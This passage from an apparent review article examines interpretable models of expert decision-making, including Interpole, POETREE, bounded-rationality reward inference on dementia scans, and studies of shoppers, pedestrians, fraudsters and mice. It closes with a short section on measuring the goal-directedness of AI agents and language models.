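| Values comparable across people | Percentage points | No | Only with a shared anchor |
| A way to trace one decision | Results, then belief, then action | Input and output only | Only after solving Bellman's equation |

Such a policy is very hard to interpret even when the network is modest in size. If the network's memory of the chart consists of 64 numbers, a standard design has more than 16,000 weights, and the investigator would learn nothing about Ames by changing any one of them.

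The reward table is easier to misread because its entries have familiar names. Adding 1 to the reward for each test and 20 to the reward for every diagnosis leaves Bell's choices unchanged, but it changes her reward for a wrong diagnosis from −26 to −6. Someone who saw only the second figure could easily conclude that she hardly minds mistakes. Jarrett and colleagues similarly complain that it is difficult to tell from a reward alone how aggressive or flexible a clinician is, and harder still to compare clinicians.

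With the planner, a supervisor can follow a single chart. Ames starts with a belief of 0.50 that the patient is ill, moves to 0.80 after one positive result and 0.94 after two, and then diagnoses. The supervisor can also see that a negative second result would have taken Ames back to 0.50, and she would have ordered another test.

Describing the state in familiar terms helps only if the description is correct. *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020) trained decision trees to imitate two hand-coded controllers and found that a plausible but incorrect description of the state severely limited how well the trees imitated them.

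A model can have all six properties without being true. For example, a model that attributes Bell's early stopping to an exaggerated belief in the test has all six, but it could still be false.

### Beliefs and boundaries

Interpole, a method that Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021) presented in *Explaining by Imitating*, has no reward at all. It describes an agent by how its beliefs change and by which beliefs lead to which actions. After action $u$ and observation $x$, the belief $b$ changes to

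$$b'(s') \propto \sum_s b(s)\,T(s' \mid s,u)\,O(x \mid u,s')$$

where $T$ is how the agent thinks the state changes and $O$ is how likely it thinks each observation is. Both belong to the agent and may differ from the truth. Each action then has a reference point $\mu_u$ among the possible beliefs, and the agent favours the action whose point is nearest:

$$\pi(u \mid b) = \frac{e^{-\kappa \|b-\mu_u\|^2}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\kappa \|b-\mu_{u'}\|^2}}$$

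The number $\kappa$ sets how consistently it does so. At zero the choices are random, and as $\kappa$ grows they become deterministic.

In the diagnosis task, the points might be at a belief of 0 for diagnosing health, 0.5 for testing and 1 for diagnosing illness. The boundary between testing and diagnosing illness is then 0.75, halfway between their points. With $\kappa = 10$, a clinician who knows the test's true accuracy diagnoses illness 27% of the time when positive results outnumber negative ones by one, and 87% of the time when they do so by two. Her supervisor can interpret the boundary as her standard of proof for diagnosing illness.

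Hüyük and colleagues also had a computational reason to leave rewards out. Improving a guess about a reward requires knowing how the best policy would change with it, which is at least as hard as solving the planning problem again. But the effect of moving a reference point has a simple formula. The algorithm alternates between estimating the patients' hidden states and adjusting the beliefs and boundaries until the fit stops improving.

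One application of the method models the decisions of doctors who saw Alzheimer's patients every six months. The states are normal functioning, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, so a doctor's belief about a patient's state is a point in a triangle with one state at each corner. A line across the triangle separates the beliefs at which doctors usually order a brain scan from those at which they usually don't. A patient's visits form a path of dots in the triangle.

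One patient had no scan at the first two visits, although the fitted policy strongly favoured one. A scan at the third visit raised the estimated belief that the patient was impaired almost to certainty, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that the doctors could have known this a year earlier. Another patient's last scan hardly changed the belief, but it was still worth ordering because, according to the model, a different result could have shifted the belief sharply towards mild impairment.

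The same approach can put numbers on vague guidelines. Suppose a guideline tells doctors to test for the subtype of a disease if there is a "significant" risk that the patient has it. If the fitted reference points are at a risk of 10% for stopping and 70% for testing further, doctors in practice treat anything above 40% as significant.

To find out whether Interpole can recover a biased belief, Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who thinks a test misses 20% of ill patients when it really misses 40%. The doctor correctly believes that the test gives a false alarm for 40% of healthy patients. After two negative results, the doctor calculates the odds that the patient is healthy as $(0.6/0.2)^2$, or 9 to 1, which equals the 90% confidence at which the doctor usually stops testing. Someone who used the true error rates would calculate odds of $(0.6/0.4)^2$, or a confidence of 69%. Interpole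 put the doctor's threshold near 90%. A rival method that first estimated the test's real error rates put it near 70%, wrongly implying that the doctor had accurate beliefs but was willing to stop at a lower confidence.

This success depended on favourable conditions. The experimenters gave Interpole the doctor's starting belief, the degree of randomness and the fact that patients' conditions do not change. The doctor's choices also contained some evidence of the bias. The doctor treats a positive result as only doubling the odds of illness and a negative one as cutting them to a third, so one positive and one negative result do not cancel out.

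Ames would be harder. Interpole finds the parameters that make both the recorded actions and the recorded test results probable. Because her behaviour never varies, any believed accuracy above 50% can fit her actions perfectly once the boundary is in the right place. The estimate then depends on the test results, which favour the true 70%. Interpole would place her boundary between 0.70 and 0.845, making her look like Bell, who reads the evidence correctly but acts on too little of it. Interpole displays beliefs and actions separately for every clinician, but the separation is informative only when the charts contain evidence about both.

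### Trees that remember

Doctors already know decision trees from clinical guidelines, which is one reason why Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, describe behaviour in that form. Their trees have soft branches. At each fork, the chance of going right is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + c)}}$$

where $x$ contains the patient's measurements and a summary of the history, and the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ come from the data. Each endpoint of the tree holds a probability for every action. It also holds a new summary of the history, which goes into the tree at the next visit, and a prediction of the patient's next measurements.

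The tree begins with one fork. The algorithm tries splitting an endpoint in two, keeps the split if predictions improve on patients outside the training set, and finally prunes branches that patients rarely reach. Starting from a published guideline instead cut training time by a factor of 1.4 on the Alzheimer's data and slightly improved one measure of accuracy.

The tree for those data leads from things a doctor can look up, such as a severity score and the last scan, to a decision. Doctors tend to order another scan for a patient with a low brain volume and a score that is not yet severe, but they stop ordering scans once dementia is clear. A reader can follow one path through the tree to a decision without learning what a belief is.

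The summary of the history is less transparent because it is a list of unnamed numbers. The printed tree may also differ from the fitted one, because Pace and colleagues keep only the measurement with the largest weight at each fork to make it readable. Suppose a fork has weights of 2 for severity and 1.5 for brain volume, no constant term, and a patient with standardised values of 0.5 and −1. The full fork sends this patient right with a probability of 38%, but the simplified one gives 73%, so a reader tracing the decision on the simplified tree would follow the wrong branch.

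The form of Interpole allows it to represent doctors who scan patients with mild impairment but stop once dementia is certain, because a straight line can separate the triangle's corner for mild impairment from the other two. Pace and colleagues argue that Interpole cannot represent this pattern because it would require separate regions for the same action. The boundary they fitted does miss the pattern.

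### Outcomes, rules and layers

A reward can be easier to understand if its terms are outcomes that doctors already discuss. *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Bica, Hüyük and colleagues, 2020) models an expert's reward as preferences over what would happen after each possible action, given the patient's history. The fitted preferences describe how the expert weighs the benefits of an action against its drawbacks.

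Suppose a drug lowers a patient's fever by two degrees but adds one unit of side effects, and a doctor is indifferent between giving it and withholding it. One unit of side effects then matters as much to her as two degrees of fever. A supervisor could compare this trade-off with another doctor's because both would be in the same units. But the estimate depends on the investigator's model of what would have happened under treatments that patients did not receive. If that model predicts that the drug lowers the fever by only one degree, the same behaviour makes side effects seem half as important to her. Pace and colleagues object that a reader still needs an opaque algorithm to get from a reward built on such trade-offs to an action.

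Some experts also follow rules of thumb that are awkward to express as a price on each outcome. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models of expert decision*, add such rules to the expert's costs. The expert chooses a plan $y$ to minimise

$$c \cdot y - \sum_r d_r z_r$$

Here $c$ contains the costs, $z_r$ is 1 if the expert applies rule $r$ and 0 otherwise, and $d_r$ is the reward for applying it. The expert must respect physical limits but can break a rule by giving up its reward. A production manager with a reward of 50 for making at most five products in each factory will allow a sixth if it saves more than 50.

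To estimate $c$ and $d$, Holani and colleagues minimise the amount by which the expert's plans fall short of the best plans under the candidate values. This is the same quantity as in maximum margin. The algorithm finds a plan that is better than the expert's under the current estimates, adds the requirement that this plan should not be much better, re-estimates $c$ and $d$, and repeats until it finds no better plan.

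They first simulated a manager with 15 products and three factories who maximises total return but never makes more than five products in one factory. A model with rules gave total return a weight of 48.8 and two irrelevant goals a weight of 1 each. Without rules, the model gave all three goals a weight of 1.0, which did not show what the manager wanted.

The example also shows why the meaning of a parameter's sign needs to be stated. Holani and colleagues report weights between −206 and −289 for the five-product rule and interpret them as a strong preference for obeying it. But the printed formula adds these weights to a total that the manager maximises, so a negative weight would penalise obeying the rule, and a reader who relied on the formula would conclude that the manager avoids the rule. Holani and colleagues may have kept the sign from their other examples, in which the expert minimises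 a cost.

Holani and colleagues' last experiment used real routes by Amazon delivery drivers in American cities, 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. Drivers often depart from the fastest route and finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting the next. They tested groupings based on parts of the zones' codes and kept two levels. They scored each predicted route by how much it differed from the real one, so a lower score is better.

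| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Distances only | 0.0633 |
| Distances and two levels of grouping | 0.0573 |
| Learned costs between pairs of zones | 0.0571 |
| Learned costs and two levels of grouping | 0.0533 |

The middle two rows show that two rules that fit in a sentence predicted the routes about as well as a long list of learned costs. The rules also made the shape of the routes more realistic. Without them, predicted routes crossed between the larger groups of zones at least 24% more often than real drivers did, while with them the number of crossings was within 4% of the real one. Still, the investigator has to think of the candidate rules, and a good score doesn't show that the drivers think in groups of zones.

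Behavior Learning, by Ma and colleagues, builds a reward from blocks that each represent an optimisation problem. They illustrate the method with Boston house prices. One block describes a representative buyer with a preference, a budget and a belief, each written as a formula. A two-layer version has two kinds of buyer, one sensitive to economic conditions and the other to location, whose preferences combine into the representative buyer's. A deeper version has a layer of five kinds of buyer, then one of three kinds of trade-off, then the representative buyer.

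These layers are readable because Ma and colleagues gave them names. The Boston data contain typical prices for districts, not the choices of individual buyers, so nobody can check the five types against five groups of people. The published diagram of the single-block model also leaves out every coefficient below 0.3, and several small coefficients could together outweigh a large one. Ma and colleagues recognise that many readable models allow more than one interpretation of the same predictions. They offer a restricted version of their model whose formula is unique under stated conditions, though the names are still a matter of judgement.

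### What clinicians thought of the models

Hüyük and colleagues asked nine clinicians from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China to compare displays. The clinicians saw a short introduction to beliefs, rewards and decision boundaries, but did not know which method the researchers had invented. The researchers gave them two hypotheses and asked which display expressed each one most easily.

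When asked about a patient's history, all nine clinicians chose the path of beliefs through the triangle over a table of all visits or the latest visit only. When asked about the doctors' policy, seven of the nine preferred the boundary to a reward function. If they had chosen at random, seven or more would have preferred the boundary about 9% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of a preference.

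The clinicians' comments were less favourable than their votes. One did not know how to interpret the scale on the sides of the triangle and thought doctors were more familiar with tables. Another found the path the clearest display but said it showed the least data. They added that the triangle seems to show a direct route from normal functioning to dementia, whereas decline normally passes through mild impairment.

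Pace and colleagues asked five British clinicians to rate how well each model helped them understand the decision-making process. The table gives the average ratings and a measure of accuracy for three tasks. On the Alzheimer's data, for example, the measure is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a scan to a visit where the doctor ordered one than to a visit where the doctor didn't, so guessing would score 0.50.

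| Model | Rating out of ten | Alzheimer's scans | Antibiotics in intensive care | Simulated treatment rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree without memory | 9.3 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Not reported |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Interpole | 7.3 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The clinicians gave their highest rating to a decision tree that did barely better than guessing on one real task and no better on the other. They may have understood the tree well, but it was a poor guide to how the doctors made decisions.

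Neither survey measured whether a model helped anyone. In a direct test, one group of clinicians would get the fitted model and some of a doctor's past charts, another group would get only the charts, and both would predict what that doctor did with new patients. They could also predict what the doctor would do if conditions changed. Someone who understands that Ames overrates the old test should predict that she would wait for a third result if she knew the correct error rate. Preferences and ratings can't replace such a test, because people may like a display that doesn't improve their predictions.

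### Does a readable model predict worse?

Ma and colleagues describe a long-standing tension between a model's accuracy and its readability, and Pace and colleagues say that a readable policy often matches actions less well. Hüyük and colleagues found almost no such loss. On the Alzheimer's data, Interpole scored 0.60 on the measure in the table, and a recurrent neural network scored 0.61.

When Pace and colleagues ran Interpole on nearly the same patients, it scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. The other four methods that both papers tested scored within 0.02 of their earlier results, so a difference in the data is an unlikely explanation. The implementation or tuning may have differed, and the matter is less settled than either paper alone suggests.

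The similar scores of Interpole and the network are also weak support for a readable model, because a score of 0.61 leaves most of the variation in scanning unexplained. If neither model predicts the doctors well, matching the network's score doesn't show that Interpole has captured how the doctors decide.

The results are clearer for a simulated doctor who treats a patient if any of the last three tests was positive. This rule depends on recent results rather than a threshold on a belief, and Interpole scored 0.84 against the network's 0.98. POETREE, which is also readable, scored 0.99. Interpole was less accurate because its structure did not suit the agent, not because readability lowers accuracy in general.

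A suitable structure can improve predictions. Holani and colleagues' best route model included the two rules, which probably helped because each pair of zones came up too rarely for the algorithm to learn the pattern by estimating each pair's cost separately. They did not test a neural network, so their results don't show whether an opaque model would have been more accurate than the readable one.

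### Stories that persuade without being faithful

People tend to believe an explanation they can follow, and a model with named states and two or three parameters is easy to follow whether or not it is right. For example, Hüyük and colleagues surveyed nine clinicians, and the hypothesis in their first question was that a scan had revealed a patient's impairment. One clinician replied that the display of beliefs was the best at describing "your (false) hypothesis". The clinician said that the patient's worsening severity scores had already made the impairment apparent, and that doctors order such scans mainly to rule out other causes. Hüyük and colleagues counted this answer as a vote for the display.

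A defender can reply that these models both explain an expert's choices and predict them. Some explanations come instead from a second, simpler model fitted to a black box afterwards, and they can differ from what the black box does. If Interpole's account of a doctor is wrong, its predictions of that doctor's actions may be wrong too, and an investigator can notice the errors.

That protection is limited, because testing predictions can reveal a false story only where it implies different behaviour. In another of Hüyük and colleagues' simulations, where the doctor was unbiased, Interpole and the rival method predicted when the doctor would stop testing about equally well. Their average errors were 5.4 and 6.3, a difference well within the margins of error. Yet the rival's error in estimating the doctor's beliefs was about 70 times as large as Interpole's.

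Hüyük and colleagues make the same "as-if" defence of Interpole, but it is harder to maintain when the model labels a diagnosis as late, because the label sounds like a criticism of a particular doctor. They applied the label to 6.5% of patients. Pace and colleagues, using a different model and a slightly different definition, found late investigations in 6.7%. The similar rates are encouraging, but the two models may have flagged different patients. A better check would be to compare the lists and ask a doctor who had not seen either model's results to review the charts.

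Researchers could also measure how readily clinicians believe unfaithful models. They could show clinicians correctly fitted models and models with deliberately altered parameters, such as a version of Bell who overrates the test, and ask which ones they believe. If clinicians found the altered models just as convincing, a high rating for clarity would be no evidence that a model was faithful.

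## What has been found in data from real decision-makers?

After working with simulated clinicians, Jarrett and colleagues applied their model of bounded rationality to real ones, using records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which follows patients at six-month intervals. From an initial 1,737 patients, they removed those without a cognitive test result and cut each record off at the first missed visit, leaving 1,626 patients with a median of three consecutive visits. They modelled one decision at each visit, whether to order an MRI scan.

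### Optimism about dementia scans

As in Interpole, the patient's hidden state is normal functioning, mild impairment or dementia. The clinician sees a cognitive rating at every visit and, after a scan, whether the hippocampus (a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease) is small, average or large. The investigators set the reward themselves, subtracting 1 for each scan and adding 2.5 once the clinician's belief in any one state passes 90%. Her neutral knowledge centres on a disease model that they had learned from the same records.

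They then estimated $\beta$, whose reciprocal measures optimism. The last column of the table shows how much each value would make a clinician favour one of two equally likely models over the other, when her action is worth 1 more under the more optimistic one.

| Patients | $\beta$ | Optimism, $1/\beta$ | Weight on the rosier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 0.259 | 56.4% |
| Carriers of ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of dementia | 601.74 | 0.0017 | 50.04% |
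| Women | 920.70 | 0.0011 | 50.03% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.0004 | 50.01% |

Jarrett and colleagues conclude that clinicians are significantly less optimistic about the three higher-risk groups, and least optimistic about the oldest patients. The gap between 56% and 50% may be real. But clinicians are practically neutral about all three groups, and the order of the groups means very little. Even if someone could directly observe which of two models a clinician relied on, telling 50.04% from 50.01% with reasonable confidence would take more than 20 million observations per group.

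The numbers probably differ because the fitting algorithm drifts among values of $\beta$ that fit the charts equally well. It proposes random changes to $\log \beta$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 and takes 10,000 steps after a warm-up. At that step size, it would typically drift from 601.74 to 2,265.30 in fewer than 200 steps. Jarrett and colleagues give no margins of error with these estimates, so readers can't tell how wide the drift was. They also don't give values for men, younger patients or people without the gene variant, which would be the natural comparisons.

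The search over $\log \beta$ also can't detect pessimism, because it allows only positive values of $\beta$. If clinicians were pessimistic about scanning older patients, the closest available fit would be a very large positive $\beta$, which is what the search returned. The results are therefore compatible with both neutral and pessimistic clinicians.

In this planner, an optimistic world model is one where the clinician's own action is rewarded, and here the reward comes from being certain of any diagnosis, including dementia. $\beta$ therefore doesn't measure how hopeful a clinician is about the patient's health, so the agreement with medical knowledge about risk isn't good evidence. Nothing in the medical literature on risk obviously implies that doctors should expect less from a scan of a woman than from a scan of a man.

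The estimates also depend on setting the reward for certainty at 2.5. Leaving later visits aside, a scan with a penalty of 1 is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of reaching certainty by at least 40 percentage points. If certainty were worth 5, a gain of 20 points would be enough. A doctor who orders a scan for a gain of 30 points would then be right, but under a model with the reward fixed at 2.5, her choice needs another explanation, such as that she expects too much of the scan. The Initiative is also a research study that schedules many scans in advance, so some of the "decisions" may come from its protocol rather than a clinician's judgement.

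As a check, Jarrett and colleagues compared how well several models predicted the scans of patients left out of the fit. In the table, calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies, so lower is better. The precision–recall score is higher when a model ranks visits with the recorded choice above the others.

| Model | Calibration error | Precision–recall score |
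|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |
| Decision boundaries, with the disease model fitted beforehand | 0.19 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.11 |
| Interpole, which fits boundaries and beliefs together | 0.17 ± 0.05 | 0.81 ± 0.09 |
| Reward inference, with the disease model fitted beforehand | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
| Reward inference, with the disease model fitted jointly | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.09 |
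| Bounded rationality | 0.16 ± 0.00 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |

The bounded-rationality model has the best calibration and the lowest precision–recall score, but the differences in precision–recall score are well within the margins of error, so readability did not clearly make predictions worse here. The models may still predict poorly. Random guessing gets a precision–recall score equal to the share of visits with the recorded choice, so scores near 0.8 are easy to reach if that choice is common. Interpole scored 0.81 on this measure, but Hüyük and colleagues, who selected the patients in the same way, reported only 0.60 for it on a measure where guessing always scores 0.50. All six models may leave most of the variation in scanning unexplained.

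### Spoken routes through a supermarket

A second group of researchers, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), tested whether the parameters of an inverse decision model carry information about the decision-maker's health. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* studied 400 older adults who took a screening test for cognitive decline in Hong Kong. Each participant told an assessor how to move a figure through a drawing of a supermarket to collect the ingredients for a dish. Partway through, the assessor also asked for something from the bakery, and at the end the participant had to pay.

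The investigators fixed the reward for everyone. A step costs 0.02, an item on the list earns 1, and an item that isn't on it costs 0.2. They solved the planning problem once, which gives a value $Q(s,u)$ for each action in each situation, and assumed that a participant acts with probability

$$\pi(u \mid s) \propto e^{c\,Q(s,u)}$$

where $c$ is that person's sensitivity to value. Suppose the right turn is worth 0.08 more than the wrong one. A participant with $c = 50$ takes it 98% of the time and one with $c = 10$ takes it 69% of the time. If the gap is 0.3, even the participant with $c = 10$ gets it right 95% of the time. A costly mistake is therefore stronger evidence of low sensitivity than a cheap one, a difference that a simple count of errors would miss.

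Two people can take the same route with very different amounts of effort, so Kang and colleagues added four more parameters for each participant, which measure how long the person speaks, how much they say, how many exchanges they need with the assessor and how long they pause. Each is relative to what is typical for describing the same number of steps. The model uses a logarithmic scale, so a value of 0.69 for speaking time means that the person talks for twice as long as is typical.

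To check the method, they simulated participants with known settings and fitted the model to them. Each estimate followed its own setting closely, with standardised slopes of 0.70 to 0.97, and hardly responded to the other four. The pattern held when they deleted 30% of the effort data. Some of this separation was inevitable because the likelihood splits into a part for actions and a part for effort. The algorithm estimates sensitivity from the actions alone, so changing how long a simulated person talks can't affect that estimate.

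They also simulated pairs of people with different settings but deliberately matched totals for speech, pauses and so on. As expected, a classifier that used the totals scored 0.50, no better than guessing. One that used the five fitted parameters scored 0.996, so the model can distinguish careful but laborious shopping from careless but fluent shopping, at least when people behave as the model assumes.

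The fitted model can also identify individual steps that were improbable for that participant. One participant with severe impairment walked past the meat counter without buying any. The step looks harmless on a map, but the model gave it a low probability. Kang and colleagues took the least probable 10% of each participant's actions and found that 29% of them led away from the next thing the participant did, compared with 5% of actions overall. The model ranked such wrong turns as less probable than other steps 90% of the time, and did the same for steps away from an unfinished purchase 98% of the time.

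These figures are less impressive than they look. The planner's reward penalises long routes, so a step away from the goal has a low value, and the model was almost certain to rate it as improbable. The result confirms that the investigators built the task correctly and can find where in a transcript a person went wrong, but it doesn't show why. A participant who misheard the assessor would look the same as one who forgot the list.

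The clinical diagnoses are a more independent test because the fitting did not use them. Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 332 participants to separate those with mild or major impairment from those with none, then tested it on the remaining 68. The table shows how often, in percent, the classifier scored an impaired participant higher than a healthy one, before and after they added the five parameters to other information. BERT and MacBERT are language models that turn what the participant said into 768 numbers.

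| Information used | Cross-validation, without the parameters | Cross-validation, with them | Held-out test, without the parameters | Held-out test, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 62.09 | 72.70 | 62.93 | 71.35 |
| Test score and subscores | 66.71 | 74.71 | 60.23 | 70.33 |
| Statistics about the route | 62.40 | 69.46 | 67.02 | 68.74 |
| BERT | 67.64 | 72.46 | 70.33 | 75.63 |
| MacBERT | 65.85 | 72.61 | 67.35 | 74.88 |
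| The five parameters alone | | 70.39 | | 66.79 |

In cross-validation, the five parameters alone did better than any other source of information. On the held-out participants, they did worse than both language models and slightly worse than the route statistics. Adding them improved the results in every row, which is the best evidence in the study that they contain information the other measures lack.

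The gains were uneven when the classifier also had to separate mild from major impairment. Kang and colleagues found that adding the parameters to the test score raised the average score on held-out participants from 68.46 to 78.13, but adding them to BERT lowered it from 70.80 to 68.91. With only 68 people, a score near 70 has a margin of error of at least 12 points. Comparisons between classifiers tested on the same people are more precise, but differences of two or three points could still easily be due to chance.

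Errors could also enter at an earlier step, when a language model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, converted the spoken directions into moves on the map. Kang and colleagues checked 20 of its transcripts by hand and found 19 correct, which is compatible with an error rate as high as one in four. Someone who speaks unclearly could get a low sensitivity estimate because the language model converted their directions incorrectly.

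### How far ahead pedestrians and drivers plan

Kim and colleagues also rely on outside measures in their study of planning depth, but their model is far more flexible. They used public data from Jeong and Ahn (2026) for the road crossing and from Lee and colleagues (2024) for the motorway. From these data they trained several policies that share one reward but differ in how many steps of reward they count directly, from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. The policies use a learned estimate of the reward after those steps. A separate network weights the policies according to the situation.

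Kim and colleagues' comparison of models shows where the improvement over assuming unlimited foresight came from. The figures are the percentages of actions each model predicted correctly on road layouts and traffic scenes not used in training.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One limited depth | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Several depths, with weights fixed for each episode | 61.7 | 67.5 |
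| Several depths, with weights that depend on the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
| Behavioural clone | 68.9 | 79.4 |
| A fixed rule based on the time to a collision | 48.5 | 79.4 |

For pedestrians, most of the gain came from assuming limited foresight, though that step also dropped a term from the reward. Letting the depth of foresight vary with the situation added three points for pedestrians and more than four for drivers, about half of the drivers' total gain. These improvements in prediction give some support to the claim that people adjust how far they look ahead, with stronger support on the motorway than at the crossing.

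But the behavioural clone beat every model with a reward, and the fixed rule also beat them on the motorway. This model fails the standard set by Jarrett and colleagues, that a readable model should not predict much worse than a black box. The gap is wider for predicted probabilities than for top choices. With five possible actions, uniform guessing has an average loss of $\log 5$, or 1.61. The model's loss was 1.58 for pedestrians and 1.51 for drivers, while the clone's was 0.95 and 0.62. A model that often picks the right action can still have a loss that high if it sometimes gives the right action a very low probability. A probability of 0.001 in one case out of ten adds 0.69 to the average.

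Separating the reward from the policy revealed a difference between them that a clone can't show. In every type of situation at the crossing, the inferred reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still, but participants more often stood still in six of the ten types. On this reading, people always want to cross, and they wait because of what would happen next. Retraining the model from a different random start gave similar rewards, with correlations of about 0.80 for pedestrians and 0.87 for drivers.

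The link to personality is weaker. Kim and colleagues tested two predictions, one about anxiety and one about impulsivity:

| Measure from the model | Questionnaire | Correlation | After allowing for task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a pedestrian's depth varies | Anxiety | −0.30 (p = 0.033) | −0.23 (p = 0.108) |
| How a pedestrian's depth changes near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | −0.18 (p = 0.214) | −0.25 (p = 0.080) |
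| How a driver's depth changes near a vehicle | Motor impulsivity | +0.29 (p = 0.048) | +0.42 (p = 0.003) |

The correlations with impulsivity have opposite signs in the two tasks. Kim and colleagues explain this by saying that pedestrians generally plan less far ahead near a vehicle, while drivers plan further ahead, and that impulsive people shift in the same direction as everyone else, but more. This is possible, but an explanation that fits either sign is easier to confirm than one that predicts a particular sign.

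The correlation with anxiety depends on how long the network that weighs the depths is trained. With early stopping, which gave the best predictions of people's choices on new layouts, the correlation was −0.08, which amounts to no link. It was −0.30 at the length Kim and colleagues used and −0.34 at twenty times that length, while predictions got steadily worse. They chose their training length by a rule that took account of prediction and of how consistent the depth measures were across training runs, so there is no sign that they picked it for the correlation.

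They also tested whether they could recover depth measures from simulated participants. They recovered the ranking of people by how their depth changes near a vehicle well, with a correlation of 0.90 for pedestrians and 0.77 for drivers, but the ranking by how much depth varies less accurately, at 0.59. When they simulated people whose mix of depths never changed with the situation, the method still produced more than half as much variation as before, and a similar correlation with anxiety (−0.24). Anxious people may therefore differ in their usual mix of depths and not in how readily they adjust it.

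"Depth" may also not be the right name. Every policy accounts for the distant future through its learned estimate, and the number of steps only determines how much it relies on that estimate. Near a vehicle, the shallow pedestrian policies stand still about 35 to 42% of the time and the deep ones only 22 to 25%, because the deep ones step back or sideways more. The fitted weights alone could equally be read as showing whether a participant tends to wait or dodge. Kim and colleagues call the measure a proxy for foresight.

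### Fraudsters and laboratory animals

Some applications infer only a reward. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with real sequences of fraudulent payments from Ant International, a payment company. An action is the next payment, including the card, the device, the amount and the wait before it. The reward is a weighted sum of readable features, some of which depend on what just happened, such as switching to a new card on the same device after the system rejects a payment. If real fraudsters do this more often than the model's simulated ones, the algorithm raises that feature's weight.

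He and colleagues report that fraud detectors improved more when trained on these simulated payments than on those from competing methods, and that the weights helped analysts find suspicious stretches in real records. The improvement in detectors is evidence that the simulated payments resemble real fraud, but it is weaker evidence that the weights represent what fraudsters want, since different rewards can lead to the same payments.

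Neuroscientists use a method closely related to inverse decision modelling, called inverse rational control. It assumes that an animal, like Ames, makes the best choices given a mistaken picture of the world, and it estimates both that picture and the reward. Jarrett and colleagues count the papers on it by Zhengwei Wu, Minhae Kwon, Xaq Pitkow and others among the very few earlier works that did not assume a nearly ideal agent. Kwon and colleagues (2020) extended the method to continuous movement by training one neural network to act well under every combination of settings. They could then calculate how probable a recorded path was under any combination without solving the planning problem again.

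The method recovered the right settings in their tests on simulated animals. It did so again in *Rational Thoughts in Neural Codes* (2020), where Wu and colleagues added simulated brain activity to the simulated animals. These results show that the approach could work on a real animal whose behaviour fits the assumptions, but not whether any real animal's behaviour fits them.

In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) modelled real mice exploring a labyrinth. They represented the reward as a blend of several fixed maps of the maze in changing proportions, which suits an animal whose needs change during the experiment, such as a mouse that wants water at one moment and something else later. However, they assumed that the mouse knows its way around when it plans, so a mouse that was still learning the maze could appear to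 be changing its goals.

### Artificial agents

The same mathematics can measure how strongly an artificial agent pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start with a reward that the agent might be pursuing. They find the noise level at which a maximum-entropy agent with that reward best predicts the behaviour, then compare its predictions with uniform guessing among the $k$ available actions. For a single decision the score is

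$$\max_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\alpha(u \mid z) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\big]$$

With two actions, an agent that always picks the better one scores 0.69, one that picks it 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that picks at random scores zero. In small grid worlds, the score fell as the experimenters made an agent's moves more random. A similar subtraction for the pedestrians Kim and colleagues studied, without readjusting the noise, gives 0.03 per decision for the Kim model and 0.66 for the behavioural clone, where the maximum is 1.61.

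A high score does not identify the agent's real goal. If the investigator assumed that Ames knew the test's accuracy, every penalty between 10.8 and 31.9 would give her the highest possible score, while her actual penalty of 36 would give a lower one. Ames pursues her goal perfectly given what she believes, but the investigator would mistake her false belief for a lack of direction.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with part of this problem by measuring abilities separately. They gave language models tasks with simulated blocks and tested each model on the component skills. From those results they worked out how well the model could do on a whole task if it fully used its skills, and compared this with its actual score. For example, if random moves would score 20, full use of its skills would score 80, and the model scores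 65, it has achieved three quarters of the possible improvement over random moves.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently. The experimental design is close to what Jarrett and colleagues had in mind. The experimenters state the goal in the prompt and measure the agent's limits instead of assuming them, which leaves fewer unknowns that could distort the estimate.

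### What each study checked

The studies checked their models in different ways, and a success in one column of this table doesn't make up for a gap in another.

| Data | Prediction of new choices | Recovery of known settings | Agreement with an outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia scans | About as good as a black box | Only on the simulated diagnosis task | Claimed for risk groups, but the parameter concerns the value of scans |
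| Grocery shopping | Not reported | Good | Modest, with clinical diagnoses |
| Crossing and overtaking | Better than unlimited foresight, worse than a clone | Good for the change near vehicles, weaker for variability | Weak, with questionnaires |
| Inverse rational control | Not tested on animals in the two papers above | Good | None |

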